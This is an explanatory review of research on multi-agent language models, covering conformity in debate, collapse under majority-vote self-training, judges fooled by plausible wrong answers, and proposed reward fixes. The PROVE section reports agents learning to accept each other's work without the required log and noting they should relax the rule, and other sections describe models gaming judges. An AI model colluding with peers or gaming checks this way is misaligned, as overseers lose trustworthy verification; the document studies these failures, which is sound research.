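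Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. It also lowered the accuracy of seven groups on MMLU, whose exam questions are easier than those in MMLU-Pro, and of four groups on school maths problems. The largest fall, from 40% to 28%, was on MMLU in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

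Deference to the majority can't explain these losses by itself. If two agents say A and one says B, the majority answer is A whether or not the third agent gives in. For the group to do worse, an agent must abandon a correct majority, or three agents who all disagreed must settle on a wrong answer. So some agents were probably persuaded by bad arguments, not just outnumbered.

Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers the agents abandoned, and in many cases increased it. The researchers conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures. But a sentence in a prompt may be too weak to override a trained habit, so sycophancy could still be one of the causes.

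### What a second look achieves alone

Agents in a debate also get another chance to think. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separates this benefit from the effect of reading other agents' answers. The study used teams of ten identical models, which answered once and then revised twice before voting. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of a longer prompt alone.

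The table shows the teams' final accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of maths problems with unusually large numbers, and on difficult subjects from MMLU.

| Questions | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
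| | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six cases, and even unrelated reasoning beat debate in five. Debate used two to three times as much text as self-correction. The differences for Llama could easily be due to chance. Most of the other results are also less certain than they look, because the reported margins of error were calculated as if three runs on the same 100 questions were 300 different questions.

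Ministral's very poor result on GSM-Hard may have little to do with deference. The researchers limited each GSM-Hard answer to 350 tokens (words or parts of words), and Ministral wrote longer answers after reading other agents' reasoning. When they tried the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's answers in debate were unusable, so they raised the limit for those questions to 1,024 tokens.

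Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard are better evidence. On average, 90.1% of its agents agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, yet the debating teams were less accurate. Deference to the majority is a plausible explanation. It could preserve a mistake that agents working alone would have corrected, though it would not make the first vote worse. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer almost as often with two peers (69.4% of the time) as with nine (73.4%).

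### Which changes did the other agents cause?

The high level of agreement after self-correction shows that identical models can converge without reading one another's answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change their answers with and without seeing those of others. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers studied 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Starting each time from its own first answer, each agent answered again in three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

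Here, "strict conformity" means that an agent keeps its answer after reconsidering alone but switches to another agent's answer after seeing it. The two main percentages are shares of different totals, and neither is a share of the answers that changed.

| What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changed its answer after reconsidering alone | 1,923 of 5,200 pairs | 37.0% |
| Strict conformity, among pairs that were stable alone | 960 of 3,277 pairs | 29.3% |
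| Strict conformity, among all pairs | 960 of 5,200 pairs | 18.5% |
| Strict conformity, among changes made after seeing others' answers | 960 of 2,436 changes | 39.4% |

In 55.1% of the 2,436 changes, the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same one. Counting every change as conformity would therefore have greatly overestimated it. Even the 29.3% may be too high, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try.

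The results also depend on the wording and the model. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing the others' answers made Qwen3-Plus change its own less often.

Of the 960 cases of conformity, 349 turned a wrong answer into a right one, 295 turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a less favourable finding by Qu and colleagues that wrong agreement among peers did more harm than right agreement did good.

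Hao and colleagues found that debate made individual agents more accurate but did not improve the group's decisions. On the disputed questions, agents were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after full debate. But majority votes across all 4,900 questions were right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. If most of the agents are already right, correcting the others does not change the outcome of the vote.

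### Agreeing in order to be accepted

When a question has a right answer, it is hard to tell whether a model agrees with other agents to gain their approval or because their opinions might help it answer correctly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) therefore asked six models to vote on questions with no right answer, such as whether a room should display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference, followed by a statement that other members of the group preferred the other fruit.

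Four of the six models gave in more often when told that everyone would see their vote than when told that the ballot was anonymous. Five gave in more often when told that the vote would affect how others evaluated them. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public vote but responded strongly to being evaluated.

These models behaved as if approval mattered to them, although nobody was going to reward them. They may have learned this from preference training or from the many descriptions in their training text of people giving in to pressure.

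Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, found that across 15 models, those that deferred more to users also tended to defer more to other models. In the three models they examined internally, pressure from a user and pressure from a group shifted the network's activity in similar directions. This suggests a shared mechanism, but not that preference training created it, since a model that is unsure of its answers might defer to anyone.

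### Before and after training

A direct test would compare the same model's deference to its peers immediately before and after preference training. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close by comparing the base version of each of four open models with the version trained to follow instructions. They asked each model questions it could answer correctly alone, after other participants had all given the same wrong answer.

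The trained version conformed less in all four cases, with large reductions for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and small ones for Mistral and Qwen2. If training to please people were the main source of deference, one would expect the opposite. One reason may be that a base model predicts text, and after five participants have answered B, the most likely next line is another B.

The comparison still doesn't isolate preference training, because instruction-following models also go through supervised fine-tuning, which could have the opposite effect. A better test could use the models in which Yang and colleagues studied sycophancy toward users, because the developers released copies from each training stage. A stronger experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for answers that raters prefer and the other for correct answers, and then compare how they behave in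 a discussion. None of the studies described here ran either test.

Other evidence is indirect. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) found that GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, made models broadly better at handling peers' opinions, while supervised fine-tuning helped mainly in easy cases. This shows that training can change how much models defer, but not where the deference came from. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models deferred more to opinions attributed to human experts than to other language models. The paper suggests preference training as a possible reason but doesn't test it, and giving experts more weight is often sensible.

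Newer models still conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) asked frontier models the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and found that the consensus shifted their answers.

### Telling models which peers are sycophantic

Making agents more independent can prevent good changes of answer as well as bad ones. Hao and colleagues encouraged independence in the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. This reduced both harmful and helpful changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy, so agents need some way to tell which peers to believe.

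In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, discuss a user's claim about the answer to an exam question. The researchers had already measured how often each model endorsed a user's wrong claim when its own answer was different. During the discussion, they gave each model a label for each of its peers, on a four-step scale from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

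These labels raised the majority's final accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points on 15 new subjects. Without labels, accuracy tended to fall as the discussion went on, and the small Llama models had a lot of influence. With labels, accuracy rose and the Qwen models became more influential. Labels based on random numbers helped less, so the gain did not come only from mentioning sycophancy.

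However, the user was wrong every time, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The explanation that came with the labels mentioned users' "incorrect stance", which may have encouraged agents to disagree. The labels also measured deference to users, not to other models, so a model with a good label might still give in easily to its peers. Repeating the experiment with users who are right half the time would show whether the labels help agents judge claims or only reject them.

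## Language models that reward one another

The models in those discussions were not rewarded when the others agreed with them. Some training methods do reward agreement, usually because nobody has a list of right answers to train on. Experts work slowly, and on the hardest questions they may do no better than the model. But a language model can judge thousands of answers in an hour. The simplest of these methods needs only one model.

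### Matching the majority of one's own answers

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, a model answers the same question several times. The most common final answer serves as the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward. The model therefore approves its own answers. The method works if right answers match one another more often than wrong ones do.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model samples five, each wrong with a probability of 60%. The majority is wrong if at least three of the five are, which has a probability of

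10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

So training rewards the wrong answer 68% of the time, and the model becomes more likely to give it. Once 70% of its samples are wrong, the majority is wrong 84% of the time, and at 80% the majority is wrong 94% of the time. The same process improves the model's answers on questions where only 40% of the samples are wrong at the start, because the majority is usually right.

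In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out the long-run effect of this training. Each fully optimised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, much as in Shapira and colleagues' formula for training on raters' preferences. With a factor of 2, an answer that makes up 60% of samples rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. They prove that its probability approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. Training makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favoured, but adds no information about whether that answer is right.

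They also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was right. On the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

### Early gains, then zero

Becoming more confident helps a model that is usually right but inconsistent. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems with the majority reward. At first it matched or outperformed a copy trained on the right answers when tested on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. This happened with nearly all of the many settings the researchers tried. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

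In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, its final answer was 0 regardless of the question. On a question about how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed.

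In tests by Rahman and colleagues, only the models specialised in maths improved reliably with this reward. The researchers attribute the failures to weak reasoning before reinforcement learning began, because the failing models often reached right answers by steps that didn't support them. A Llama model that had failed improved under the majority reward after first learning from worked solutions, and it improved more if it had also received extra pretraining on mathematical text.

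### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues found that collapse depends on the size of the problem set. With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable for all 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the model learned to raise its reward at the expense of accuracy. In three repeats of the comparison, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. When they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, it still got better at other problems. They suspect that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else.

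Their theory treats each problem separately. It explains why a model becomes certain of a wrong answer, but not why it would give the same answer to every question. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. In a simplified model with two possible answers, how strongly the network favours one of them on a given problem is

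preference = (part specific to the problem) + λ × (part shared by all problems)

The shared part could be a general preference for short answers or for the number 0, and λ measures how much it affects each problem. With 100 problems, each specific part gets 1% of the training. With 10,000, it gets 0.01%, so the network takes a hundred times as long to converge on an answer to any one problem. Every problem trains the shared part, so it can grow just as fast however many problems there are.

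If half the problems favour each answer, these pushes cancel out at first. Eventually, chance produces a small excess in one direction, which slightly tilts every undecided problem. More of their votes then go the same way, and the shared push gets stronger. When the network samples three answers per question, a problem stops amplifying the drift once one answer has a probability above 79%. A larger problem set leaves the problems undecided for longer, which gives an accidental preference more time to dominate.

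The result is a critical number of problems, above which collapse becomes likely:

critical number ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × G)

The constant 2.6 comes from simulations, and G is larger when the network starts out less certain. If the network initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, G is 0.51. With λ = 0.1, the formula then gives a threshold of about 500 problems, and the simulations gave 536. Starting at 75% raises the simulated threshold to about 8,700. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to a quarter. The number of problems therefore affects both whether and how soon the network collapses. Below the threshold, training only makes the network surer of each answer.

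Ding also trained a small neural network to determine whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The network collapsed more often with larger problem sets. It never collapsed when Ding changed it so that no parameter could shift all the answers together, and it collapsed again when such a parameter was restored. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. The numerical predictions were much less reliable. They underestimated how often the networks collapsed and were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

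An extra reward for keeping the answers balanced across problems stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the digits.

### Two models with different mistakes

A second model can supply the labels instead. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two language models answer each question 12 times. Each model earns a reward for answers that match the other's majority answer. The models share no parameters, and neither receives the other's reasoning.

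The benefit depends on how often each model is right about a given question. Call these probabilities p_A and p_B. In a simplified version of the training, a model that learns from its own votes ends up always right if it starts above 50% and always wrong if it starts below. Yang and colleagues prove that two models that label for each other, and learn at the same speed, both end up right if

p_A + p_B > 1

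and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on algebra questions and 20% on geometry, and model B is the other way round. Alone, each would end up always right on one subject and always wrong on the other. Together they have a sum of 1.1 on every question, so both end up right about everything.

A partner can also do harm. If A is right 70% of the time on some question and B only 20%, the sum is 0.9 and both end up wrong, although A alone would have ended up right. If both models have the same chance of being right, the condition is the same as for a single model. The benefit comes only from questions where one model is strong and the other weak, so the two need to make different mistakes.

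Models from different developers differ more in which problems they get right. The researchers gave 500 maths problems to pairs of untrained models. When the two models came from different families, exactly one of them was right on 29% to 33% of the problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two models from the same family or two runs of the same model. Two runs of Qwen2.5 7B gave the same wrong answer to 5.2% of the problems, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave the same wrong answer to 1.8%.

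The table shows average scores on seven tests of maths, coding and science. Each Qwen model trained with the Llama model of similar size, and one model in each pair received reworded questions so that the two models' mistakes would differ more.

| Model | Before training | Own majority (TTRL) | Other model's majority | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
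| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The pairs scored 0.4 to 1.9 points above models trained on the correct answers. These margins are small, and all the training problems were mathematical while some of the tests were not, so the result doesn't show that a peer's vote is a better training signal than the correct answer. The advantage over TTRL was much larger late in training, after TTRL had collapsed. By the end, the two larger models scored about 22 points higher on a maths test than when trained alone.

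A weak model can also help a strong one. Qwen2.5 7B reached 57.4% when it trained with the 3B version, but only 55.8% when its labels came from a 3B model that did not learn. Part of the gain therefore came from the weaker model's improvement.

Neither model gains anything by giving a particular label, so unlike the buyers and sellers on the old eBay, they can't benefit from trading favourable labels. But the reward doesn't prevent both from drifting toward the same wrong answer. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and trained for only two passes through the problems, so a slower collapse is still possible. The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

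### Judges that reward plausible answers

Developers often have a language model judge essays, plans and long solutions. A judge without an answer key may approve any answer that looks right. In a July 2026 experiment, Qwen3 models trained on school maths problems with such a judge grading their answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of answers were approved despite being wrong. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with human evaluators.

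Judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families accepted the same errors from the trained models, so the weakness was not limited to one judge. Even a strict panel of three passed 55% of these errors. Making the judge solve the problem before it saw the proposed answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, and models trained with this kind of judge did not learn to fool it. This remedy presumably depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, so it helps least with the problems for which people most want a substitute for experts.

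Self-judging is safer when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to solve but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The judging model's accuracy dropped around step 200, as the solver began to exploit it, and then recovered, while the solver's true performance kept rising. A model already tuned to follow instructions went from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. The untuned version improved with only one of the two judging prompts they tried.

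Favouritism could also be a problem. Some models have given other models inflated grades, but a replication found that the inflation was no greater for AIs than for humans.

### Accepting a partner's work without evidence

Judges can also stop looking at the evidence. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a game that Shi and colleagues had introduced. In each of ten episodes, two agents complete a task, such as analysing some code, and then decide whether to accept each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the partner's complete work log. But the logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time.

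After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each matching verdict earns 10 points. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, then accepting it unseen earns 10 × p on average and rejecting it earns 10 × (1 − p). Accepting earns more points whenever p is above one half. In this game p was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average, while rejecting, as the rule required, earned about 1.3.

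The agents' networks don't change during the game, but the agents remember earlier episodes and write themselves private notes. After the game marked several of its rejections as wrong, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then began to accept. With Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but every agent had done so by the sixth. Both agents accepted in 65% of episodes. Among the ten models in the original study, the figure ranged from 14% to 85%, and it was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was best at the tasks themselves.

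Two language models that approve each other's work without reading the log are colluding, even if neither means to deceive anyone. Both gain by approving, and whoever relies on the check believes that somebody has read the log.

A designer could try to fix the incentive with a penalty h for accepting bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work loses a further h. Luo and colleagues show that blind acceptance still pays unless

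h > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty must exceed 11 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99, because the incentive to skip checking grows as the partner's work gets better.

Their own solution is to train agents on a different reward, which depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
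| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is now better without the log, whatever the value of p, but a correct verdict with the log earns more than refusing to look. The researchers also rewarded agents for completing their own tasks, because agents got worse at those tasks in a version without this reward.

After training on 192 six-episode games, both agents accepted without the log in 1% of episodes, down from 65%. Their task accuracy barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The game still marked most of their rejections as wrong, and they sometimes still wrote notes in favour of relaxing the rule. But after writing such a note, they accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. A trained agent also mostly kept to the rule when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts.

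An agent that rejected everything would also have scored well here, so the researchers tested a version in which agents could send the whole log. The trained agents accepted 92% of the time once the log arrived, the same as before training. They also accepted correct work without a verified log in 33% of their verdicts, down from 47.5%. In most of the trained agents' unverified acceptances, all or nearly all of the log had arrived in a slightly altered form, so the agents weren't accepting the work blindly.

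The evidence comes from ten task sequences in one game. The method also requires a trainer who can check whether the log arrived and whether the work was correct. In effect, it replaces the feedback that taught the agents to approve each other with the judgement of a trainer who knows more than they do.

### Rewarding the winner of a debate

Debate training needs less outside knowledge. Two models argue for different answers, a judge picks one, and the winner receives the reward. Because only one can win, the models can't both gain by praising each other, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

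In debate, the reward for honesty still depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge picks the right answer with probability q after hearing both sides. A model that can choose its side then wins with probability q if it defends the right answer and 1 − q if it defends the wrong one. Honesty therefore gives the model a better chance of winning only if q is above one half. Training can change q because it improves the debaters' tricks as well as their rebuttals.

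In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained language models to debate questions about long passages. A language-model judge answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy. This suggests that the opponent matters, at least when it can point to a passage that contradicts a false claim. The opponent has much less evidence to cite when neither side can check the answer.

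### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction rewards judges for agreeing with each other, but tries not to pay them for agreement that has nothing to do with the question. One simple rule is

score = (agreement on the same question) − (agreement across different questions)

The second term measures how often one judge's verdict on a question matches the other judge's verdict on a different question. The rule subtracts this term because the judges would agree that often whatever the questions were.

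Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each judge is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. On the same question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Each says yes to half the questions, so one judge's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question 50% of the time. Their score is the difference between these two rates, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

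| What the judges do | Same question | Different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 80% accurate | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is 80% accurate, the other always says yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both are always right | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both approve the longer half of the answers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Under this rule, a model that answered 0 to every science question would get no reward. But the reward for honest work shrinks when one answer is much more common. If the answer to 90% of the questions is yes, the same two judges' answers to different questions match 62% of the time, and their reward is only 0.06.

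Peer elicitation games, a proposal from 2025, build a similar reward into a larger system. One model writes answers, and several others, based on different networks, judge them. The judges earn more when their verdicts carry more information about one another's. To calculate this for two judges, the system counts how often both say yes, both say no, or they differ, and computes

(share both yes) × (share both no) − (share yes–no) × (share no–yes)

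For the judges that are 80% accurate, this is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. The system calculates this for two separate batches of questions and multiplies the results. If one judge reverses a tenth of its verdicts at random, the figure for each batch falls from 0.09 to 0.072. More generally, a judge can't raise its expected score by distorting its honest verdicts.

The guarantee doesn't cover judges who base their verdicts on something other than correctness. In the last row of the table, both judges approve long answers, whether or not they are correct. They earn 0.50, as much as two perfect judges and far more than two honest judges who are 80% accurate. In the peer elicitation game they would get 0.25 per batch, compared with 0.09 for the honest judges.

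If length has nothing to do with correctness, a judge that switches to this shortcut alone earns 0, so two independent judges may never find it. Two copies of one model can easily switch together, because training changes both in the same way. Using judges from different families, as in Co-RL, should make a shared shortcut less likely. But judges from three families accepted the wrong maths solutions in the July experiment, so using different families doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.
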